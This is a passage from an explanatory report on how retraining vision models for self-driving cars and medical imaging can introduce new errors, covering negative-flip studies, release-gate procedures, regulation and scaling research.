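D measures how far the two models' outputs differ on an image. With α = 1 and β = 5, which worked best, the penalty for differing from the old model is six times as large on images the old model got right. When only the training run changed, this cut negative flips on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. An ensemble of 16 networks had fewer flips (1.70%) and a lower error rate (25.98%), but it needs 16 times the computation for every image, which is hard to provide in a car.

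Zhao and colleagues' method, ELODI, gets most of the ensemble's benefit from a single network. The developer trains eight copies of the new version, averages their scores, and trains one more network to reproduce the averages. Ideally, the developer made the old version the same way. In the comparison below, the new network is always larger than the old one, and in the right-hand columns it was also trained on twice as many images.

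| Method | Error, larger network | Negative flips | Error, larger network and more data | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.66% | 4.30% | 24.66% | 3.52% |
| Focal distillation | 26.32% | 2.90% | 33.06% | 2.65% |
| ELODI | 23.10% | 2.11% | 23.10% | 2.21% |
| Ensemble of eight | 22.44% | 1.95% | 22.44% | 2.11% |

Focal distillation did badly when the old model was trained on only half the data, because the new model was trained to imitate a much weaker one. On iNaturalist, the old model was wrong on 78.88% of images. Ordinary retraining on twice the data reduced the error to 35.95%, with 3.82% negative flips. Focal distillation reduced the flips to 2.00% but left the error at 66.91%. For every hundred images, it avoided fewer than two new errors but left about thirty old ones that ordinary retraining corrected.

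When Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one only on images the old one had classified correctly (α = 0, β = 1), the flip rate on ImageNet was still 5.25%. They conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour on all images, including those the old one got wrong. ELODI avoids this problem by imitating copies of the new model instead of the old one.

Adding classes is harder than adding images. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on 500 ImageNet classes and retrained it on all 1,000. On the original classes, 9.15% of test images were newly misclassified. The researchers' explanation is that new classes crowd the old ones, as when adding dogs makes cats harder to recognise. Their method adds a bonus to the new classes' scores during training, so that the old classes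 have to win by a wider margin, and removes it afterwards. They also train the network to imitate both the old model and an ordinary new one. With this method, 6.09% of the images were newly misclassified, compared with 7.61% for ELODI.

Overall error hardly changed (32.88% before, 32.76% after), but errors shifted from the old classes to the new ones. Error on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Since the old and new classes each make up half of the test set, error on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. A carmaker that added scooter riders as a class could use this method to protect its pedestrian detection, but might then miss more scooter riders.

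Other methods act on the finished models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the weights of the old and new versions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old version running and choose between the two predictions case by case. Running both versions roughly doubles the computation and still requires a way to tell which prediction is right. The paper also describes training methods that cap the flip rate.

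### Fewer flips on ordinary images, more under attack

An update can also make a model lose its resistance to manipulation on some images. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a model misclassify it. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist such changes. When a more resistant model replaced a less resistant one, the attack fooled the new model on roughly 2% to 6% of test images that the old model had classified correctly under attack.

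Focal distillation made this much worse. Over ten updates, it lowered ordinary negative flips by 1.58 points on average but raised flips under attack by 11.05 points. In the worst update, ordinary error fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, while error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy and flips would have approved that version.

Much of the damage may come from fine-tuning only on unmanipulated images, not from imitating the old model. When the researchers included adversarial examples and had the model imitate both the old and new versions, flips under attack fell slightly, by 0.18 points on average, and ordinary flips fell by 1.00 point. They did not test natural disturbances such as rain or a dirty lens.

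### When a planner depends on the old version

A perception model in a car usually passes its output to other software, and a change that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy can still break that software. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. Their perception model turns camera and lidar data into a compact list of numbers, which a separately trained driving policy turns into actions.

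In the first experiment, changing only the perception model's random seed cut the driving score from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. The old and new models mapped the scene about equally well, with overlap scores of 0.593 and 0.586 against the correct map. But the new model encoded the scene differently, and the driving policy worked only with the old encoding. A more accurate perception model could cause the same failure, because higher accuracy doesn't make its encoding match the old one.

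The researchers compared several repairs. The policy can be retrained from scratch or fine-tuned from its previous state, or it can be left unchanged while a small "stitching" layer translates the new code into the old one. The table gives driving scores.

| Change to perception | No repair | Policy retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
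| New random seed | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different sensor setup | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Training on real roads instead of CARLA | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

For the different sensor setup, retraining the policy took 22.18 hours and 70,000 steps of simulated driving. Convolutional stitching took 0.91 hours and required no further driving, but it scored about six points lower than retraining. That gap could matter, because the score includes penalties for collisions. The last row makes stitching look better than it is, because the stitching layer was trained on CARLA scenes and so also helped a perception model trained on real roads to interpret simulated ones. All the driving tests used one scenario, a right turn at a junction without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic.

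Retraining the later components doesn't always help either. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) changed how they trained a model that estimates depth from two cameras, and its average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car and pedestrian detectors that depend on it, but one detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 for pedestrians.

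The new depth model was better within 20 metres and worse beyond, which plausibly explains the loss on cars, many of which are far away. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where depth had improved, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the detector found pedestrians better with the new depth model than with the old one (34.20 against 30.53). The loss therefore had an identifiable cause and a remedy, and was not just a chance reshuffling of errors.

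### Which errors moved

The negative flip rate counts a missed pedestrian and a mislabelled parked car equally. To account for severity, a developer can give each test case a weight and compare the total weight of the negative flips with that of the positive flips.

In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 3,000 new errors and 10 of the 4,000 corrected ones are missed pedestrians, and the developer counts each missed pedestrian as 100 ordinary errors. The new errors then have a total weight of 5,970 (2,970 + 3,000), and the corrected ones have a total weight of 4,990 (3,990 + 1,000). The new version does more harm, although it makes 1,000 fewer errors. The unweighted flip rate is 3% whether or not any of the flips involve pedestrians.

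Training could also account for severity by using a larger β for dangerous cases. Yan and colleagues did not try this, but they did raise β to 20 for every image the old model had got right. Flips rose to 6.94%, more than with no treatment, so a very heavy weight can increase flips.

None of the flip rates above comes from safety-critical images, so they don't show how often a retrained detector misses a pedestrian that the previous version detected. They show that retraining changes which images a model gets wrong, and Benkert and colleagues' results suggest that this happens more where data is scarce.

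### Retraining with and without the addition

A comparison of one old and one new version can't separate the effect of the added data from chance. A developer can do so with repeated training runs:

1. Train several copies on the old data, each with a different random seed.
2. Train the same number of copies on the old and new data together, with the same network and settings.
3. Test every copy on the same slices.
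4. Compare the gap between the two groups' averages with the spread inside each group.

Here is a made-up result for a slice of 200 half-hidden pedestrians:

| Training data | Pedestrians found by each of five copies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 180, 174, 183, 177, 181 | 179 |
| Old data plus addition A | 178, 184, 173, 180, 175 | 178 |
| Old data plus addition B | 161, 168, 158, 165, 163 | 163 |

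Addition A made no visible difference. A developer who had trained only one copy of each version might have seen the old one find 183 pedestrians and the new one 173, and blamed the added data for the ten extra misses. Addition B did harm. Even its best copy found fewer pedestrians than the worst copy trained on the old data. If the gap were smaller, the developer would need more copies and a statistical test to tell whether the data caused it.

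In the same runs, pairs of copies trained on the old data show how many cases flip between right and wrong by chance. If cases flip no more often between a copy trained on the old data and one trained on the new, and average accuracy doesn't fall on any slice, the third view explains the change. If accuracy on a particular slice falls across the copies, the cause is the new data or the way the model trained on it.

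Training the second group twice, once with the original number of steps and once with proportionally more, shows whether a loss comes from the new images or from less training on the old ones.

By this standard, chance can't account for all the losses in earlier experiments. In most of the settings where Compton and colleagues found a loss, the gains and losses followed the pattern expected from a hospital shortcut. Random reshuffling would rarely produce that pattern so consistently. The losses Zhang and colleagues found after merging lidar recordings also had causes that specific corrections could largely remove.

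Even if the new data isn't the cause of the errors, a particular copy may still be unsafe. If the developer releases the copy that found 173 pedestrians, cars that run it will miss more people than before, regardless of its group's average. The developer could release the copy that found 184 instead, but part of its lead is probably luck on those 200 images, so it needs to be tested on new ones. With ELODI, the comparison takes less extra training because the method already requires eight copies of each version. Those copies can serve as the two groups if the old and new versions differ only in their data.

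## The view that release checks must catch what training cannot prevent

On the fourth view, before a developer updates a fleet, they must show that the new version of the network is no worse than the old one at the cases where an error injures people. Some added training data will do harm, through a shortcut, a gap in the labels or chance, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which data will. The developer must test the particular copy being released, because it may perform differently from the average of the copies that training could have produced. Safety engineers and regulators often think this way, since they treat a changed brake or infusion pump as unproven until someone has tested it.

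A release gate is a test that a new version must pass before release. The procedure below has seven steps, starting before training and ending after release. No single rulebook prescribes all of them.

### A record of each addition

Before training, the developer writes down where the new images came from, which sensors recorded them, which classes the annotators marked and by what rules, how often each label occurs, and which weakness the new images should fix. Some conflicts can be found from this record alone. A count of labels by source would have shown that edema is about twenty times as common in one of Compton and colleagues' X-ray collections as in another. A list of annotated classes would show that a set of traffic-sign images has no labels for the pedestrians in them. If the new version later fails a test, the record also narrows the search for the cause.

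The record leaves out any difference that nobody thought to write down. At Mount Sinai, researchers noticed how ward X-rays differed from emergency X-rays only when they looked through the images by hand. People also can't use the record to predict the errors that come from chance in retraining.

Regulators have begun to discuss what such records should contain. In September 2025, the UN's working party on automated vehicles had before it a proposal for assessing AI datasets, according to *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

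### A frozen test suite for each hazard

The developer then lists the ways a perception error could injure someone and collects a separate set of test cases for each. The EU's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, since amended, include a method for making such a list. It starts with ordinary events, such as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and then makes the conditions extreme, for instance by blocking part of the view. Under the rules, these extremes should not be limited to values already in databases. The rules for automated parking specifically mention children and prams, which might be rare in a general set of pedestrian test cases.

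A suite is frozen if its cases and labels stay the same from one version to the next, so that a change in the score must come from the model. The developer also has to keep the cases out of training. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so each recording (or in a hospital, each patient) must go entirely into either the training set or the suite. A data engine that searches the fleet for images resembling past failures will also bring in near copies of the test cases unless engineers exclude them. Tesla's unit tests are a simple kind of hazard suite.

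A hospital's test suite might contain only X-rays of collapsed lungs from the site where they are rarest. It should evaluate the model at the threshold doctors will use, because AUC would not reveal a shift in the model's scores.

These suites catch losses only on hazards that somebody has named. They also miss any flaw they share with the training data, such as a game engine that draws every roadside with the same texture.

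### A limit on the loss in each suite

For a hazard h, let A_old(h) and A_new(h) be the shares of cases that the two versions get right, and let m_h be the largest loss the developer will accept. The gate is then

release only if A_new(h) ≥ A_old(h) − m_h for every h

This rule doesn't include average accuracy, so no gain on routine images can offset a loss on a hazard. Any limit below ten points would have blocked the earlier hypothetical update that doubled the number of missed pedestrians.

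A limit on each update can still permit a slow decline. If m_h is one point and the developer compares each version only with the one before, ten releases can lower a suite's score from 95% to 85% without any of them failing the check. The developer can prevent this by also setting a fixed floor, or by comparing each candidate with the best version so far.

Gains can hide losses within a suite too. A new version that finds 20 more adults and 20 fewer children at night gets the same score as the old one. Engineers will notice only if they check each negative flip, which is feasible with a few hundred cases. Any limit on losses also allows losses smaller than the limit, and how small the limit can usefully be depends on the number of cases in the suite.

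### Errors weighted by what the car can still do

The gate above counts a pedestrian as found or missed, but for a car it matters *when* the detector finds them. A car travelling at speed v, which reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, needs this distance to stop:

vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and firm braking of 7 m/s², that is 20.7 metres. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at a shorter distance D, and the car has at least begun to brake before it arrives, it hits them at a speed of

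√(v² − 2a(D − vt))

Suppose that a developer compares two versions on two pedestrians standing in the car's path.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the open, first detected at | 30 m | 60 m |
| Half-hidden pedestrian, first detected at | 22 m | 18 m |
| Average distance | 26 m | 39 m |
| Speed at which the car hits the first pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| Speed at which the car hits the second pedestrian | 0 | 22 km/h |

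The new version detects pedestrians 50% farther away on average, and in more frames of the video, so its recall is also higher. But the car hits a pedestrian it would have avoided with the old version. Detecting the other pedestrian at 60 metres instead of 30 has no safety benefit here, because the car could already stop in time.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's danger-weighted score applies a similar idea to a whole test set. In a release gate, the developer should apply such weights within each suite, because if all results are combined into one weighted total, many small gains can again offset one severe loss.

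Weighting catches late detections that an ordinary score counts as successes, and it lets the developer ignore worse detection of distant parked cars. But it depends on assumptions about the rest of the car and the road. On a wet road where the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop, and it would have hit both pedestrians even with the old version.

### Replay and simulation

To test the whole system, developers feed recorded drives to the old and new versions and compare what the planning software does with each version's output. Replay is inexpensive and uses real images, but the recorded traffic can't react to the car's new behavior. If the new version makes the car brake earlier, a cyclist in the recording still swerves at the same moment, and after a few seconds the scene no longer matches anything that could have happened.

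In a simulator, other road users can respond to the car, and testers can repeat a scene, such as a child running into the road, a thousand times at slightly different speeds. Simulating the full system also shows whether the planner can't use the new model's output. When Li, Xiao and colleagues changed only the random seed of their perception model, this problem made the driving score collapse, and no test of the perception model's accuracy would have caught it.

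The failures that simulation misses depend on how closely its images resemble the real world in the respects that matter to the model, which is hard to judge by eye. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real road images with generated versions of the same scenes, using three fixed models that predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The locations of these changes show what evidence the model relied on.

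A model can steer correctly in a simulated street because of something in the simulated sky, so matching outputs do not show that it used matching evidence. On 60 pairs of images from scenes that the generators had not trained on, output agreement had almost no relation to the difference in evidence. The rank correlation between them was −0.07 for steering, −0.05 for drivable area and −0.02 for lane lines, where −1 would be a perfect relation.

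However, the outputs did not match well to begin with. With the ordinary generator, the drivable areas that the model marked in the real and generated images overlapped by only 0.38 on average. The generator with the highest overlap, 0.58, made some of the worst-looking images of the ten, and Safaei and colleagues class it as a failure. Their evidence maps are also noisy, since a second method of finding the evidence ranked the generators differently for two of the three models. None of the models detects pedestrians. The study is a good reason not to accept a simulator just because its outputs look right, but it does not estimate how often a simulated test would lead to a wrong release.

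For a release decision, the simulator needs to measure the *difference* between two versions accurately. If it makes both versions miss ten extra pedestrians, it may still rank them correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when the added training data came from the same simulator, because only the new version was trained on that simulator's peculiarities. A developer can check the simulator by rebuilding recorded failures in it and seeing whether the versions that failed on the road also fail there.

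### Running the new version unseen

The next step is to run the new version in shadow mode, alongside the old one but without control of the car. Tesla does this to collect training data, but it also works as a release check. It catches changes in the world since the test suites were frozen, such as a new type of scooter, and faults that appear only on the car's own hardware.

Engineers look mainly at cases where the two versions disagree. There will be a great many, most of them harmless, so engineers have to start with those in which a person may be in the car's path. If both versions miss a pedestrian, this comparison won't show it, but later frames can help. Once the pedestrian is ten metres away, both versions will probably see them, and engineers can work backwards to find when each version should have seen them.

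In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 100 km a day, a situation that arises once in ten million kilometres will occur about three times a month. That is enough to reveal a gross failure but not a modest loss of accuracy. Testing is easier in hospitals for some diseases. If a hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day and 0.31% of them show a collapsed lung, a model whose output is hidden from the radiologists will process about one case a day, and the radiologist's report provides an independent answer to check it against.

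Because the new version doesn't control the car during this test, the test doesn't show how other people would respond to it. A version that would brake more often for shadows looks merely cautious in the log, but on the road the driver behind may run into the car.

### Staged release and rollback

The developer therefore releases the new version to a small part of the fleet first. This catches problems that arise from the car's own behaviour, but it exposes some people to a system that might be worse. A small release is also poor at catching rare injuries. If 1% of the same fleet runs the new version for two weeks, those cars cover 140,000 km. Even if the update caused one additional injury every million kilometres, it would probably cause none in that time.

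Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so developers can monitor those instead. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission presentation describing a test of such warning signs on records of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. These measures suit rear-end collisions better than cases where the detector misses a pedestrian, because the car then records no distance to that pedestrian.

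Rollback, returning every car to the old version, limits the harm from errors that the release checks missed. It works only if the old version still fits the car's maps, sensors and planning software, so developers have to rehearse the rollback before release. It also brings back the errors that the update had corrected. A hospital must also re-read the images that the faulty version cleared. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules on automated driving include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

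### What the rules ask of a retrained model

Six sets of rules matter most for cars and medical devices. They differ in whether they require results on particular hazards or groups of people, or only an orderly process.

| Rules | Status | Results or process? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Voluntary standard for road vehicles | Results by hazard, against criteria that the manufacturer sets |
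| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles | Mainly process; the developer sets safety requirements and shows that the AI meets them |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard for autonomous products | Process; a safety case without fixed pass marks |
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Not yet binding | Evidence by scenario, mostly without numerical limits |
| FDA guidance on change control plans (2025) | Recommendations, but an authorised plan binds the manufacturer | Results against criteria in the plan; results by patient group if the plan includes them |
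| EU AI Act (2024) | Law, with most duties for cars left to vehicle rules | Accuracy for specific groups of people in the documentation; no limit on loss |

None of them contains a general rule that a new version may not do worse than the old one on any hazard.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for example when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian carrying a large box. The manufacturer looks for conditions that trigger such errors, decides how much risk is acceptable for each hazard, and tests whether the system stays within that limit. If the function changes, the manufacturer must revisit the analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI, including the life cycle of datasets and monitoring in use. Under UL 4600, the developer maintains a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. When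 the product changes, the developer must check which claims are affected. All three let the manufacturer set the numerical limits, so a company can follow them carefully with either a strict or a lax limit on missed pedestrians.

The UN's rules come in two forms. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Countries such as the United States, China and Canada can use it as a template, but it does not bind them by itself. The second form, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

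According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show through a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover what is reasonably foreseeable, and the manufacturer must report serious events after release. Virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative as saying that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

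A retrained version that handles half-hidden pedestrians worse than the old one can still satisfy the human-driver rule, provided it remains as good as a careful human. The rule sets a minimum standard for every version, which the gate with limits on each suite may not do, but it doesn't by itself forbid a regression that stays above that minimum.

Regulators are still discussing how much of the approval process a retrained model must repeat. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises a UN position that AI updates must not significantly modify certified functions without recertification. A more recent document on GlobalAutoRegs treats any retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, followed by a controlled software update. In October 2026, however, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through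 the manufacturer's own management system, with control of data and changes, so that model updates would not need re-approval. That would increase reliance on the manufacturer's own release checks. If those checks compare only averages, an auditor could find every procedure in order and still miss worse performance in safety-critical cases.

The US currently has no federal safety standard for automated driving, so the manufacturer decides which checks an update must pass. The road safety agency NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

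The FDA's guidance for medical devices comes closer to the procedure above, because a change control plan has to state in advance what results a retrained model must reach. If a version misses those criteria, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. The plan also has to compare the modified device with the unmodified one and consider the combined effect of several modifications, which addresses the slow decline that limits on each separate update can allow. The guidance asks for data that represent the intended patients by characteristics such as age, sex, race and disease severity. But it sets no maximum drop in performance for any of these groups, so their protection depends on what the manufacturer wrote into the plan and the FDA accepted.

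The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. After such a modification, a high-risk system, such as diagnostic software that needs outside certification, must go through a new assessment. Planned retraining does not necessarily require one. When the provider adds data it had not planned for, it has to know whether the data affected the system's compliance. An average score can't show this, and a provider who never tests the system on rare patients could sincerely conclude that nothing important had changed.

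### Ageing suites, tuning and delay

A frozen test suite gradually becomes less representative of the conditions a model faces. As new vehicles appear on the streets and hospitals buy new scanners, a model can keep a perfect score on hazards from five years ago while failing on this year's. Defenders of release gates reply that the developer can add cases without removing the old ones. The developer then runs both model versions on the enlarged suite, which keeps the comparison fair, and reports the scores on old and new cases separately. The added cases need labelling, and someone must still anticipate a new hazard or see it cause a failure before adding it to the suite.

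Teams also learn to pass their own tests, often without intending to. Suppose retrained copies of a network find an average of 170 of the 200 pedestrians in a test suite, with a standard deviation of 5. If the team trains twenty copies and submits the best, that copy will typically find about 179. On new pedestrians, it may do no better than the others. A second suite helps if a separate group holds it and the developers see only whether they passed. Even then, each attempt gives the developers a little information about the suite, so the group has to limit the number of attempts and replace the cases from time to time.

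The third complaint comes mainly from manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, supported the UN's global regulation but warned that heavy documentation could slow the repeated updates that improve these systems. It also objected that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without guidance on how many scenarios are enough. The industry has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the second point is fair, because a release check with no defined end to its testing can delay a good update indefinitely.

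Delaying a release can also injure people. Suppose the current version causes two dangerous misses a week that a new version would prevent, and full testing takes two weeks. Waiting then allows four misses. If the untested version has some chance p of a hidden fault that causes ten misses a week for the four weeks before anyone notices, releasing it at once leads to 40p misses on average. Immediate release is better only if p is below 10%. The developer rarely knows p, but can estimate it roughly from how often earlier candidates failed the full test.

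A company that needs an urgent fix usually has other choices. The frozen suites run automatically and may take only hours, so the fix can go through them while the longer simulation and road tests wait. The company can also remove the danger without a new model, by keeping its cars off the roads where the failure occurs or by switching the function off. UN guidance under discussion in 2026 would allow such judgement. Under a proposed amendment that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, the manufacturer would analyse every reported occurrence but decide what to correct by weighing the consequences against the impact of making a change.

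## Do larger models and better data mixtures remove the losses?

If a larger network or a better data mixture could prevent the losses, release gates would have little left to catch. The experiments with the clearest losses don't rule this out. Many of them used small networks and simply merged the sources, and balancing the X-rays or correcting for the lidar sensors undid part of the harm. Several recent studies, some on models with billions of parameters, test parts of Elluswamy's claim that a model with enough capacity can improve on everything at once.

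### Larger models and misleading backgrounds

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models trained to match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Such a model can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short description of each class and picking the closest match.

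The researchers measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two sets of images with misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. Models usually do worst on blond men, who are rare in the data. In UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each car appears against a city or country background and next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, and both the background and the object can mislead the model.

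To isolate the effect of size, they picked eleven sets of models, with the same design, training data and image resolution within each set. These gave 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model.

| Test | Average change in the larger model | Pairs that improved | Pairs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
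| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

Results on UrbanCars varied widely around the average. In one series of four models, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as size increased. The whole average loss comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Their nine pairs lost 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 pairs gained about 1.5. Increasing model size therefore does not reliably remove the losses, though it is not harmful in itself. A developer who moved to a larger model and checked only ImageNet would nearly always see an improvement, whether or not worst-group accuracy had improved.

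The same unevenness appears across all 194 models. Sarridis and colleagues compared number of parameters with score using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the larger model always scores higher and 0 if size and score are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Within UrbanCars, it was 0.52 for cars whose background and neighbouring object both fitted the car, and 0.16 for cars where both were misleading. Larger models apparently benefited more from helpful surroundings than from the car itself.

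Training data had a steadier effect. The correlation between the size of the training set and the score was 0.59 on ImageNet, 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars, and it remained at 0.54 for the cars with two misleading cues. Four of the training sets came from a single project that collected unfiltered web images at different scales:

| Training images | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
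|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 82.1% | 60.8% |

More data helped a great deal on both tests, but at different stages. The last increase did nothing for UrbanCars and added almost 30 points on CelebA. (The figures are averages over whichever models were available for each set, so model design may explain some of the difference.)

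Filtering the data had similarly mixed effects. Sarridis and colleagues emphasise that models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute this 25-point gap to the filtering alone, although the two averages also cover different models. For the 1-billion-image set in the table, a filtered version raised CelebA's worst group from 52.7% to 81.1% but left UrbanCars at 62.0%.

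These results support half of the first view. More and better data generally helped the worst group, while extra capacity didn't reliably help it. But the study compares finished models and doesn't track any one model before and after training data is added. A carmaker that adds 17,000 night images to a set of 850,000 is also making a far smaller change than any step in the table.

### When a group's share of the data matters

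The simplest way to improve a mixture is to make the groups equal in size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues did this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) by discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs remained, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. On CelebA, about 5,500 of 163,000 portraits remained, and worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.6%.

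Across two image and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with ordinary training and 78.8% with balancing. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, reached 80.5% but took about seven times as long per pass through the data. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data" when the worst group matters most.

Knowing the groups was most useful for choosing among trained models. When the researchers chose settings and stopping points by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points with balanced training and 15.6 points with ordinary training. Using the groups to choose models probably also explains much of why ordinary training did so well on Waterbirds here, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. A labelled test set for each group can therefore improve a model even if the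 training data has no group labels.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that for many groups, their share of the training data makes no difference to accuracy. They fine-tuned a trained model on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and classifying skin lesions. For each pair of groups, they fitted straight lines to accuracy against share and averaged the two slopes.

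The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. At 0.14, a group's accuracy would rise by 14 points as its share went from none to all of the training set. For age in the chest X-rays, the slope was 0, and the model did just as well on older patients when the fine-tuning data included none of them. In the skin images, the collection a picture came from did matter. The model was almost 10% less accurate on one collection when it was trained without any of that collection's images.

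The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit: scarcity in the original training data, poor initial accuracy, and a lopsided ratio of sick to healthy cases. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original data, but increasing their share in fine-tuning didn't reduce the model's loss on them.

The distance between the groups in the model's internal features did predict the benefit. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sorts red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the network's features hardly distinguish red digits from green ones, so it can learn from green digits alone and still classify red ones. But it needs different features for low and high digits, and its accuracy on low digits drops sharply when it is fine-tuned only on high ones.

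### What the bound guarantees

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a group's share of the training data can matter. They measure how separated two groups are by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the fractions of each group that fall within any one region of the feature space. It is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they don't overlap. They compare sick older patients with sick younger ones, and healthy older patients with healthy younger ones.

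Suppose this distance is at most ε for each label, and two classifiers use the same features but learned from different mixtures. For any group a,

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc(a) is accuracy on the group and Acc is accuracy overall. In words, a change in the mixture can change a group's accuracy by at most twice the separation, plus any change in overall accuracy. The classifier works only from the features, so it can't treat two groups very differently if their features are nearly the same. With a separation of 0.01 and no change overall, the group could gain or lose at most two points, even if one of the mixtures contained none of its members.

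The limit gives little information when groups are well separated. For low and high digits, the measured distance was 0.17, which allows a change of up to 34 points. The formula also holds only if each label is equally common in both groups or if accuracy gives each label equal weight, as it does in Alloula and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, a different mixture of hospitals could move the decision threshold and greatly change accuracy at one hospital, even with ε at zero.

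The pattern held outside the conditions of the proof. When the researchers retrained whole networks instead of only the last layer, separation still correlated with sensitivity to the mixture (0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and type of training), and the effects on loss were up to ten times as large. They also tested two radiology models that other teams had trained on more than a million images each. Balancing the fine-tuning data by camera view or imaging procedure raised group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race did little, which was the order predicted by the measured separations.

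Idrissi and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the two teams changed different things. Idrissi and colleagues balanced groups defined by both label and attribute, such as blond men, which breaks the link between hair colour and gender. Alloula and colleagues changed how common an attribute was. Balancing can therefore help either by removing a shortcut or by supplying examples of a group that looks different to the model.

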